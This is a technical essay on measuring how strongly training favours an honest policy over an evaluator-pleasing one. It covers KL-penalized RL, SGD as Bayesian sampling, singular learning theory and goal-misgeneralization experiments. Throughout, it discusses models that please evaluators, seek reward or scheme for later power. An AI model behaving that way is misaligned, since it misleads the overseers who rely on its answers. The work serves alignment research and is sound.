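In the proposer's experiment the pressure is a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact formula that looks just like the one above. For a given prompt, the algorithm looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, and the coefficient β sets how much it costs to move away. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Because the probabilities have to sum to one, add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

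r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + C, where C is the same for every answer. The best policy is therefore proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets π₀(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

For two answers, the constant cancels. If a is A's answer to a hard problem and b is B's, the two are equally likely under the best policy when

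r(b) − r(a) = β ln[π₀(a) / π₀(b)].

With odds of 9,999 to 1 and β at 0.1, the break-even reward gap is 0.1 × 9.21, or 0.92.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked this condition in a small simulation. One answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the starting policy. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, which is the reward gap of 0.25 divided by the log probability gap of 1.90 nats. In the simulation, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

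In this formula, the pressure in nats is the reward gap divided by β, so the gap alone doesn't determine the pressure. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a gap of 0.0092 would offset odds of 9,999 to 1. Two laboratories could apply the same reward for errors and still differ a hundredfold in pressure if their values of β differed by that factor.

The formula also describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), developers often get much the same effect as the penalty by stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, but the mathematical result probably does not hold formally for that kind of implicit penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a very small β can drive it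 to put nearly all its probability on a few rewarded answers. A language model can easily learn one fixed answer word by word, and the small penalty barely discourages it. An experiment with such a small β might miss the predicted break-even point even if the odds in the starting model are known exactly.

### Odds over answers and odds over runs

A more basic limitation is that the formula for rewards gives odds over one model's answers, while the proposer needs odds over training runs.

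If every run of a learner ends in A, but the resulting models slip on 1% of hard problems and give the seventh grader's answer, the odds over answers are 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.46 is then enough for the best policy to give B's answer half the time. But the prior odds of A over B are infinite because no run ends in B, so under Bayes' rule no finite pressure would make the two policies equally likely outcomes. Treating the 4.6 nats as the log prior odds would wrongly imply that one run in 100 ends in B.

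The model at the break-even reward has not learned B half the time, either. It chooses between the two answers afresh on each problem.

A second learner learns A without any slips in 99 of 100 runs and learns B in the remaining run. When researchers pool the answers from all its runs, 1% are again B's. For this learner, the log prior odds really are 4.6 nats. Researchers can't distinguish the two learners from the pooled percentage, so they have to record which run each answer came from and check whether B's answers are concentrated in a few runs.

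There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish the two. For a given reward, β and starting model, the KL-penalized objective has a single optimal policy. If training always reached it, every run would end in the same policy regardless of the random seed, leaving no spread of outcomes to count. Runs differ because training does not fully reach the optimum.

Sampling is one of them. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, simulates a learner without a KL penalty that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same top reward. If each update used the exact average over all possible actions, the initially likelier of the two would come to dominate, as in the analysis of tied policies by Barzdukas and colleagues. But real updates use a limited sample, so an action that happens to come up early is reinforced and then comes up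 more often. In the simulations, this led runs that all began with the two actions equally likely to end with different policies. The final policies varied less with larger batches and smaller steps.

Batch size can therefore change the odds over runs without changing π₀. With a 60–40 start, exact updates would move every run toward the 60% action. The odds over answers would start at 1.5 to 1, even though no run would favor the 40% action. Geodesic lists the distribution over runs in real language models as an open question.

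Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated the difference in an actual language model. They finetuned Gemma 3 1B on a mixture of two policies, each of which begins its answers with a name, Alice or Bob. The finetuned model used each name about half the time. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions that Alice answers correctly and Bob refuses, and the probability of Alice rose to essentially one in all five random seeds. Because the reward favored Alice, this result doesn't measure the prior odds, but it does show that how often a model uses each policy before training is a poor guide to which policy it ends up with.

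Researchers can still use a reward as pressure by raising it in steps, counting the runs that end in each policy, and fitting the line as before, with the reward gap on the horizontal axis. The slope then converts reward into nats. The KL formula doesn't guarantee that this slope will be 1/β, because 1/β is the conversion rate for answers.

### What has to be true for the equality to hold

The break-even pressure equals the log prior odds under four premises:

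1. Training selects policies as Bayes' rule would, so the share of runs that end in each policy is proportional to its prior share times exp(the pressure in its favor). *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses the same kind of odds to model which of two known strategies a network follows as it trains, but whether finetuning a large model works this way is an empirical question.
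2. The researchers know how many nats the pressure is worth. If they don't, they need several levels of pressure to estimate it, and the worth per unit has to stay the same between the tested levels and zero, or change in a way they can model.
3. The pressure changes nothing else. Examples of seventh graders' mistakes may also teach the model what those mistakes look like, which makes B easier to carry out. If this made B ten times as likely to begin with, break-even would come at about 6.9 nats instead of 9.2, and the researchers would report odds of 1,000 to 1.
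4. A and B are the only candidates. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) makes the same simplification when it assumes that the probability is concentrated in two regions of parameter space and vanishes everywhere else. If some runs end in a third policy, A and B can be equally likely well before half of the runs end in B.

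## Whether real training weighs policies this way

Applying Bayes' rule to a neural network amounts to drawing its weights (its adjustable internal numbers) at random many times and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. Each policy then appears among the networks kept in proportion to its share of the weight space that fits the data. Nobody could build a large model this way, because almost every random network fails. Real training instead uses gradient descent to search for a good network. The break-even calculation works only if this search ends in each policy about as often as the random procedure would.

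### Gradient descent compared with random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* for small networks that sort inputs into two classes. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small batch of examples. They identified the function a network had learned by its answers on a fixed set of test inputs. With 100 test images, a function would be a string of 100 zeros and ones, and two networks with the same string would count as having learned the same function, whatever their weights.

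They estimated two probabilities for each function. The first is the probability that training produces the function. To estimate it, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random weights, stopped each as soon as it classified every training example correctly, and counted how often the function appeared. The second is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function, given that it fits the training data. They estimated this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network whose layers are infinitely wide.

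The two probabilities were close for several kinds of network, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They were also close for Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, and for three other variants. Functions that fit the training data perfectly differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude in their probability under random draws, and training mostly found the tiny fraction with the highest probability. These functions tended to be simple and make few test errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main source of inductive bias is the network's architecture rather than SGD.

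The match was not exact. Switching between variants of SGD changed the probabilities slightly but measurably, as did changing the batch size, though changing the learning rate (the size of each step) could compensate for the batch size. An error that is small relative to hundreds of orders of magnitude can still matter here. Getting the odds wrong by a factor of ten is an error of 2.3 nats, a quarter of the 9.2 nats that correspond to odds of 9,999 to 1.

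The experiment also tests only half of the premise, because it includes only functions that get every training example right. Each example therefore either eliminates a function or has no effect on its odds against the other survivors, whereas the break-even calculation needs examples that shift the odds gradually. Mingard and colleagues' results are good evidence that training follows the prior shares, at least in small networks trained from scratch, but they provide no evidence that 5 nats of pressure multiply the odds by 148, as Bayes' rule requires.

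*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD to a process that moves the weights to reduce the loss while adding random noise. If SGD's noise were equally strong in every direction and never changed, SGD would draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−C/T), where C is the total loss and T is a temperature that rises with the noise. Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of one. At a temperature of two, each nat of evidence would shift the log odds by half a nat, so the log odds would still be linear in the evidence, but with a slope of 0.5.

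*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studies SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, this bouncing approximates Bayesian inference. But the analysis covers the weights near one optimum, while the proposal depends on how often training ends near an optimum where the model is honest rather than one where it pleases the evaluator.

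### Estimating prior odds from volume

If training does select policies by their share of weight space, researchers could try to measure those shares directly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a method that could do this. They move a trained network's weights in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original's by more than a set amount, such as an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. If they measure volume under the distribution used to initialize the weights, it equals the probability that randomly initialized weights fall in that region.

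For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimate this probability at 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 830 million nats.

The log prior odds of two policies would be the difference between two numbers of roughly this size, so detecting a bias of 9.2 nats would require an accuracy of about one part in 90 million. The simplest version of the estimator is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low, because it tends to miss the rare directions in which the weights can move a long way. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by using information that Adam already stores to sample those directions more often. Their estimates are still usually too low, and the ratio of two such estimates is accurate only if their errors nearly cancel.

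A policy also covers more than the region of weight space around one network. Two models can both answer hard problems honestly with quite different weights and wording, so researchers would have to add up the volumes of many regions to measure the honest policy. Counting training runs avoids this, since every run that produces an honest model counts toward that policy, wherever its weights end up.

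Scherlis and Belrose think it is "likely false" that real training follows Bayes' rule exactly. Within a single region, SGD favors some weights more than the rule would. They endorse a weaker claim, that the probability of training reaching a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, regardless of which weights training favors inside it. This would be enough for the proposal, which counts policies rather than individual settings of the weights. Their measurements fit the general idea, since networks that had overfitted and generalized badly occupied smaller regions. However, they suggest that optimizers such as Adam may partly cancel the advantage of large regions. If so, the choice of optimizer could affect the prior odds by more than the slight differences Mingard and colleagues found.

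For finetuning, the relevant weights are those near the pretrained model's. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests random changes to a pretrained model's weights, keeps the altered models that do well on a task, and finds that these models are dense around the pretrained weights. Researchers could adapt this to the seventh-grade example by keeping the altered models that solve the easy problems and checking how they answer hard ones. They would still need about 30,000 such models to be fairly sure of seeing a policy with a 0.01% share, but each candidate would need only a test, not a training run. They would also have to check whether finetuning finds the policies in the same proportions.

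### A price that depends on the amount of data

Volume also explains the free-energy formula, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behavior. Without its constant term, the formula is

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

As before, n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss at a region's best setting, and λ is the region's complexity. The difference in F between two regions is their log odds in nats.

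λ is defined by how fast the volume of weight settings with loss within c of the minimum shrinks as c approaches zero. That volume shrinks in proportion to c^λ. For example, if a model has one weight θ and a loss of θ², these settings lie between −√c and √c, so their volume is proportional to c^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. With N weights that all affect the loss in this way, λ is N/2. It is lower when some weights hardly affect the loss, so a low λ is a sign of a simple solution that does not need precise weights.

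The second term of the formula follows from this definition. With n examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a setting whose average loss is c above the best by exp(−nc), so only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best keep much of their probability. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln n.

Suppose λ is 5 higher for the evaluator-pleasing policy B than for the honest policy A, and the constant terms are equal. The two policies are equally favored when B's total loss is lower than A's by 5 ln n, or 5 ln n / n per example. The last column of the table gives the share of labels that would have to be evaluator mistakes to reach that point if each mistake favored B by 0.05 nats.

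| Training examples | Total advantage B needs (nats) | Advantage per example (nats) | Mistaken labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 0.0345 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 0.0046 | 9.2% |
| 100,000 | 57.6 | 0.00058 | 1.2% |

The total advantage needed to overcome a bias rises with the amount of data, while the advantage needed per example falls. The bias therefore has no single measured value. Two laboratories using different amounts of data could correctly report 34.5 and 57.6 nats for the same model and finetuning algorithm.

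The effect of extra data depends on their labels. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 easy problems with correct labels would multiply the odds in favor of honesty by 10 billion. But if the evaluator gets 2% of the labels wrong in the way B predicts, honesty is favored at 1,000 examples and disfavored at 100,000. The evidence from mistakes grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only with log n, so an error rate that is harmless in a small finetuning set may change the outcome in a large one.

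Research on grokking supports the idea that the amount of data can determine which of two solutions a network learns. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Researchers proposed that memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general rule does not, so there should be a critical size at which the two are equally efficient. As they predicted, when a network that had already learned the general rule was trained further on a dataset below that size, its test accuracy fell back to a low level.

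### A small test with two algebraic groups

The formula predicts that when two solutions fit the data equally well, training should produce the one with the lower λ. Another team tested this on networks learning the multiplication tables of groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, under rules like those of addition. The researchers chose two groups of 120 elements whose tables agree on 55% of their entries, and trained networks only on those entries, so a network that learned either group would get every training example right.

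Of 100 networks, about 4% learned one group and 6% the other. The remaining 90% or so memorized the entries without learning either group. The researchers then trained 10,000 networks on two smaller groups, S4 and A4 × Z2, each with 24 elements. Of these, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4 × Z2, and 93% learned neither. The odds were therefore 13 to 1 in favor of S4, or about 2.6 nats.

Networks that learned S4 tended to have a lower estimated λ, as the formula predicts. But they also tended to have a lower training loss, and the two quantities were highly correlated across all the networks. Since both terms of the formula favored S4, the result cannot show how training weighs loss against λ. The researchers also failed to find a measure of the groups that predicted which one a network would learn.

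Many networks learned neither group, which may be a problem for the proposal. Some of these also had a low λ and a low loss, perhaps because they had found simple solutions that nobody had thought of. Similarly, the model in the seventh-grade example could learn a policy other than A or B, which are just the two that people have named.

### Path dependence

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, so the order of the evidence cannot matter. In real training, early examples change the weights, which affects what the model learns from later examples. Training is path-dependent when its outcome depends on this history.

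The team that studied groups found a clear case in which earlier training continued to matter. They first trained networks on a random sample of one group's full table, so that the networks reliably learned that group. They then continued training on only the entries that the two 120-element groups share. If training sampled by Bayes' rule, the starting point would eventually have stopped mattering, and most of these networks would have ended up like those trained on the shared entries from the beginning. Instead, only 7% partly lost the group they had learned (8% with the groups swapped). Longer training might have changed more of them, but finetuning is usually short and always starts from a model with a long training history.

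Settings that do not appear in Bayes' rule also matter. A participant in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* reports that in experiments on modular arithmetic, networks found the general rule much faster and more reliably when the learning rate started fairly high. Changing the learning rate could therefore alter the measured odds between two policies even if the model and data stay the same.

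Chance events early in training can sometimes determine which policy a model learns. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small chat model 60 times with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In some runs the model came to claim humanlike feelings, in one it became a Party loyalist, and in another it produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project. Self-reward probably exaggerates the effect, since a model that drifts toward some style can start rewarding that style, whereas a fixed answer key would not change with the model.

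The opposite problem occurs when runs barely differ. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* uses a classification task that networks can solve with either a counting rule or a hierarchical one. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type behind current language models, learned different rules depending on the random seed and the training settings. For the LSTMs, the odds of learning the hierarchical rule are so high that counting runs gives only a lower bound on them.

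Finetuning may often resemble the LSTM case, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Added pressure would still eventually switch the runs to the other policy, but they might all switch at nearly the same pressure. With a slope of one, it takes 4.4 nats to go from 10% of runs ending in B to 90%. If the same change happens within 0.2 nats, around a break-even point of 9.2, the slope is about 22. Extending the line to zero pressure then gives log odds of about 200 nats against B, which for practical purposes means that B never occurs. Researchers who looked only at the break-even point would have predicted B in one run out of 10,000 without pressure. In such a case the break-even pressure is a safety margin, the amount of contrary evidence training can absorb before its outcome changes, rather than a measure of B's probability.

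### The dispute over loss and inductive bias

In the free-energy formula, one nat of loss offsets exactly one nat of complexity. Readers of Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) disagreed about whether training has any such exchange rate. The report is about whether training might produce models that behave well in order to gain power later. In some arguments about this, people imagine several policies, work out which would get the lowest loss, and conclude that gradient descent is likely to select that one.

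One commenter replied that loss "just does not constrain training that tightly." Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. A small model can also reach a substantially lower loss by learning from a larger model's output probabilities than by ordinary training, even when ordinary training runs until the model stops improving. So ordinary training misses better settings that the small model can represent.

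A defender of the arguments answered that gradient descent selects for some combination of loss and inductive bias, "but we don't know the exact tradeoff." The defender suggested that researchers could hold one fixed and reason about the other. The objector at first found this somewhat more reasonable, but then denied that anyone knows gradient descent selects for such a combination.

This objection has little force when the policies are compared on correctly labeled easy problems. The two policies are assumed to have equal loss there, so the choice between them does not depend on how tightly loss constrains training. The objection is stronger against the added pressure, which works by giving B a lower loss or a higher reward. If training responds only loosely to such advantages, the share of runs that end in B may hardly change at low pressure, or may change irregularly. Experiments at several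 levels of pressure would show whether this happens. If the share instead rose steadily in a straight line with pressure, that would be evidence against the objection.

The commenters also disagreed about which policies are simple. The defender argued that an evaluator-pleasing model has to memorize many facts about its training, while a model with a long-term goal could work them out when needed. Another commenter replied that the machinery for working them out also takes up weights. Nobody offered a value of λ for either model. The defender was unsure which of the two was more likely, but thought both would probably beat an aligned model in most cases that matter. If that is correct, honesty is the disfavored policy, and researchers would have to apply the pressure in the other direction.

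### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has dynamics of its own, and they partly resemble Bayes' rule. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability π(y) of an answer changes in one training step. In simplified form, it is

Δπ(y) = η π(y) f(y) + noise,

where η is the step size and f(y) is the answer's effective advantage. This combines how well the sampled answers score with how much training on each of them affects y. Biologists use equations of this form, known as replicator equations, to describe how a trait spreads through a population.

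If we ignore the noise, a small step multiplies π(y) by about exp(η f(y)). For an answer a from the honest policy and an answer b from the evaluator-pleasing one, the odds of b over a grow by a factor of exp(η[f(b) − f(a)]). The steps add up on the log scale, as evidence does. If the exponent stays at 0.01, it takes about 921 steps to bring odds of 9,999 to 1 against b to even.

In practice the exponent won't stay constant, because f depends on the probabilities of all the answers, which change during training. The noise also matters more for a rare answer, because the model seldom produces it and so is seldom rewarded for it. These odds are over one model's answers, and can differ greatly from the odds over runs.

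Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, considers traits rather than single answers. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning setups and models. They argue that measurements give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that dominate discussion of how traits spread. The 2023 proposer also suggested measuring inductive bias quantitatively.

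The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simple count makes this plausible. Suppose 10,000 training steps are split evenly among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 steps, but with a thousand environments it can do so in only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 steps either way. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with its toy model.

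Pleasing the evaluator also works on every kind of question. A developer who adds new kinds of easy questions might therefore shift the odds toward the evaluator-pleasing policy even if every label is correct. The break-even pressure would then depend on the variety of the training examples as well as their number.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that the grader wanted one thing and someone else, such as the user, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the original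 result may be specific to the model used in the first study.

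## Experiments that measured the pressure needed to change a generalization

The calculation of prior odds assumes that pressure changes the outcome of training in a regular way. Researchers have tested something close to this assumption on pairs of rules simpler than honesty and pleasing an evaluator, such as two ways of classifying sentences or two goals in a video game. They knew both rules in advance, and they varied the pressure or counted how much was needed to move models from one rule to the other. Most measured pressure as the share of training examples on which the two rules disagree, while others used the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps.

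### Grammar against surface patterns

The idea of comparing biases by how much contrary evidence is needed to overcome them predates the 2023 proposal. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if two models both learn the wrong rule from ambiguous data, the one that needs fewer disambiguating examples to learn the right rule has the weaker bias against that rule.

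The researchers used RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards and that people finetune to classify text. They pretrained twelve versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. They then finetuned each version to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the other sentences had neither. A model could therefore learn either a grammatical rule about the main verb or a surface rule about the word "the". Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

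Warstadt and colleagues tested each finetuned model on sentences that had only one of the two features, and scored it from 1 (it always follows the grammatical rule) to −1 (it always follows the surface rule). They also finetuned the models on unambiguous data for each feature alone, and excluded results where a model could not learn the feature from that data. The seventh-grade experiment needs the same check.

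The experiment varied the pressure by replacing 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with disambiguating ones.

| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating examples at which the grammatical rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 (the change is incomplete at 1%) |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
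| About 30 billion | About 0 |

More pretraining weakened the bias toward surface rules. Without any disambiguating examples, the public model was already in the middle of the switch from surface to grammatical rules, so its break-even pressure, averaged over the tasks, was close to zero. Most of the smaller models could detect the grammatical features when no surface feature competed with them, but didn't use them when one worked equally well.

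These break-even points are rough because each row pools 20 tasks that differ a lot. The models seldom relied on sentence length but had a strong bias toward using capitalization. When the choice was between a rule based on irregular past-tense verbs and one based on capitalized words, the public model needed 10 examples to learn the grammatical rule, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

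Each combination of task, pretraining size and level of pressure had only nine runs (three pretrained models, each finetuned at three learning rates). Even if all nine follow the surface rule, the true share of runs that would learn the grammatical rule could be as high as 28%. The results therefore locate the break-even point to within a factor of about three, and the runs are too few to estimate the slope that would convert examples into nats.

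### Predicting how much evidence a model needs

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict from the pretrained model itself how much evidence it would need to adopt the intended rule. They hypothesized that it would need less when the feature behind that rule is easier to extract than the competing feature.

They measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations of the sentences. To calculate it, they trained a classifier on a small block of data, added bits for its mistakes on the next block, retrained it on both blocks, and repeated this for the remaining data. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description length.

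One synthetic test trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The surface rule was "the sequence contains a 2". When the intended rule was "the sequence contains a 1", the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data contradicted the surface rule. When the intended rule was "the first number equals the last", the network still failed with a large part of the training data contradicting the surface rule.

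They then finetuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and an older type of network to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They tested 20 pairs of features, using an initial 2,000 training sentences and seven rates of counterexamples from 0% to 50%. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to its competitor, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations ranging from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the intended feature was the easier one, models often learned it without any counterexamples.

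If the result carried over to honesty, a developer could rank models by their bias without running a series of finetuning experiments under pressure. However, the description lengths are not log odds, even though bits can be converted to nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For two of the four synthetic rules, the description length exceeded 200,000 bits, which is more than it would take to send the 200,000 labels one at a time. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to classifiers overfitting when they had seen little data.

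The evidence threshold also differs from a break-even point, because Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model scored above 0.99 on the test. If the criterion were instead that 99% of runs learn the intended rule, meeting it would take ln 99, or 4.6 nats, beyond break-even under the Bayesian formula. A learner with prior odds of 10 to 1 against the rule would break even at 2.3 nats and reach the threshold at 6.9, while a learner with no bias would break even at zero and reach the threshold at 4.6. Comparing the two thresholds would make the learners look much more alike than they are.

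Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the intended feature was a rating above six. The word "review" appeared before the high ratings, so the model could use that word instead. The counterexamples were prompts with "review" and a low rating.

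Models earned high reward on counterexamples when these made up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task based on counting spaces. The order of the tasks again followed extractability.

High reward on the counterexamples did not guarantee that a model had learned the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues tested prompts that had the intended feature but not the misleading one, a combination that never occurred in training. Training on more counterexamples clearly improved the reward on these prompts only in the rating task. In other tasks, the models may have learned a separate response for each kind of training prompt. With many counterexamples in the space-counting task, reward dropped sharply on prompts that had both features, possibly because the model wrote negative text for every prompt, which is correct for all the counterexamples but follows neither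 rule.

Cruz and colleagues disregarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. Disregarding these runs is sensible for studying models that people would actually use, but an estimate of the odds over runs has to include them, since they are also outcomes of training.

### Moving the reward in a game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

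Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a share of the training levels. Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when the share was 2% than when it was zero, and larger shares made them more likely still. No share between zero and 2% was tested, so the experiment doesn't show what share would make the two goals equally likely.

An agent that runs right will also hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on coins at the end of the level collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That is 3.63% better than a baseline that only moves and jumps to the right, and even this small advantage may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a researcher could wrongly conclude from the 59% figure that the agent pursues the coin more often than not. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental collection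 by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

The position of the moved coins also matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level later collected coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze, with cheese placed within a region around the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A reward just short of the usual spot is only weak evidence that the agent should pursue the reward rather than the spot, since an agent heading for the spot will probably run into the reward anyway. Counting such levels as full disambiguating examples would overstate the pressure needed to change the generalization.

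A more recent experiment, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), varied the share of disambiguating levels over a much wider range, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods in which an adversary picks levels with high regret, meaning that the agent earns much less than the best possible agent would. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on disambiguating levels, so the adversary usually finds and replays them. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all of these methods produced the right goal at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version did so in every game at every nonzero share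 they tested, but it used the exact best reward for each level, which researchers normally don't know. With a cruder estimate, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

The thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore depend on the training method as much as on the pair of goals. The adversary also changes the pressure on the agent. If one level in 1,000 is disambiguating but the adversary replays such levels in a fifth of the training, the agent gets 200 times as much contrary evidence as it would at the original share.

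Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a threshold. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can be optimal on ambiguous levels and loses at most 1 on each disambiguating level. If disambiguating levels make up a share α of training, the policy's average loss is at most α, so training may end with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, for instance, a 4% share might not be enough to change the outcome.

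Under Bayes' rule, every disambiguating example shifts the odds, so doubling the data while keeping the share of such examples at 4% doubles the evidence, whereas in the theorem it leaves the average loss unchanged. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible and does not model inductive bias. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to vary the share and the total amount of training separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report one such test, in which substantially longer training made agents in one game slightly more robust.

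### Counting the runs that learn each rule

Most of these experiments report averages over a few runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) come closest to reporting a break-even point across runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they trained 80 models at each level of pressure.

The models learned to turn statements into questions. A simple statement such as "The dog will run" becomes "Will the dog run?" This fits both a rule that moves the main auxiliary verb and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on "The dog that can bark will run". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can bark run?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that bark will run?"

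All the training questions were ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues applied pressure by varying the proportions of other sentences in the training data, some with a structure that encourages the grammatical rule and some with one that encourages the word-order rule. When sentences encouraging the grammatical rule reached 10%, average accuracy on disambiguating questions jumped from near 0% to 80%.

At 10%, individual models scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so an average of 80% means that most of them had learned the grammatical rule. The break-even point was therefore below 10%.

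The odds did not keep rising as the Bayesian formula predicts. Suppose the log odds rose by 4 nats over the first 10% of grammatical sentences. If they continued in a straight line, they would rise by another 36 nats by 100%, and a model would practically never learn the word-order rule. Yet some of the 80 runs learned it at 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the grammatical sentences may not have been diverse enough. If so, the later ones added little evidence because they resembled the earlier ones. This departure from a straight line is a problem for any estimate that extends the line back to zero pressure.

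Model size matters too. With 90% grammatical sentences, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Models with six layers split into two groups. Counting runs by policy therefore makes sense only when a model can learn both policies.

These models learned from scratch. Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to finetuning, with the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most of the 80 runs failed to learn the answer format. With 10%, the runs split into those that had learned it and those that hadn't, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The share of runs that learned the format therefore rose gradually with the share of questions, as the break-even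 method requires. But part of each network started from different random values, a source of variation that ordinary finetuning lacks. The two outcomes were also success and failure at one task, not two competing policies.

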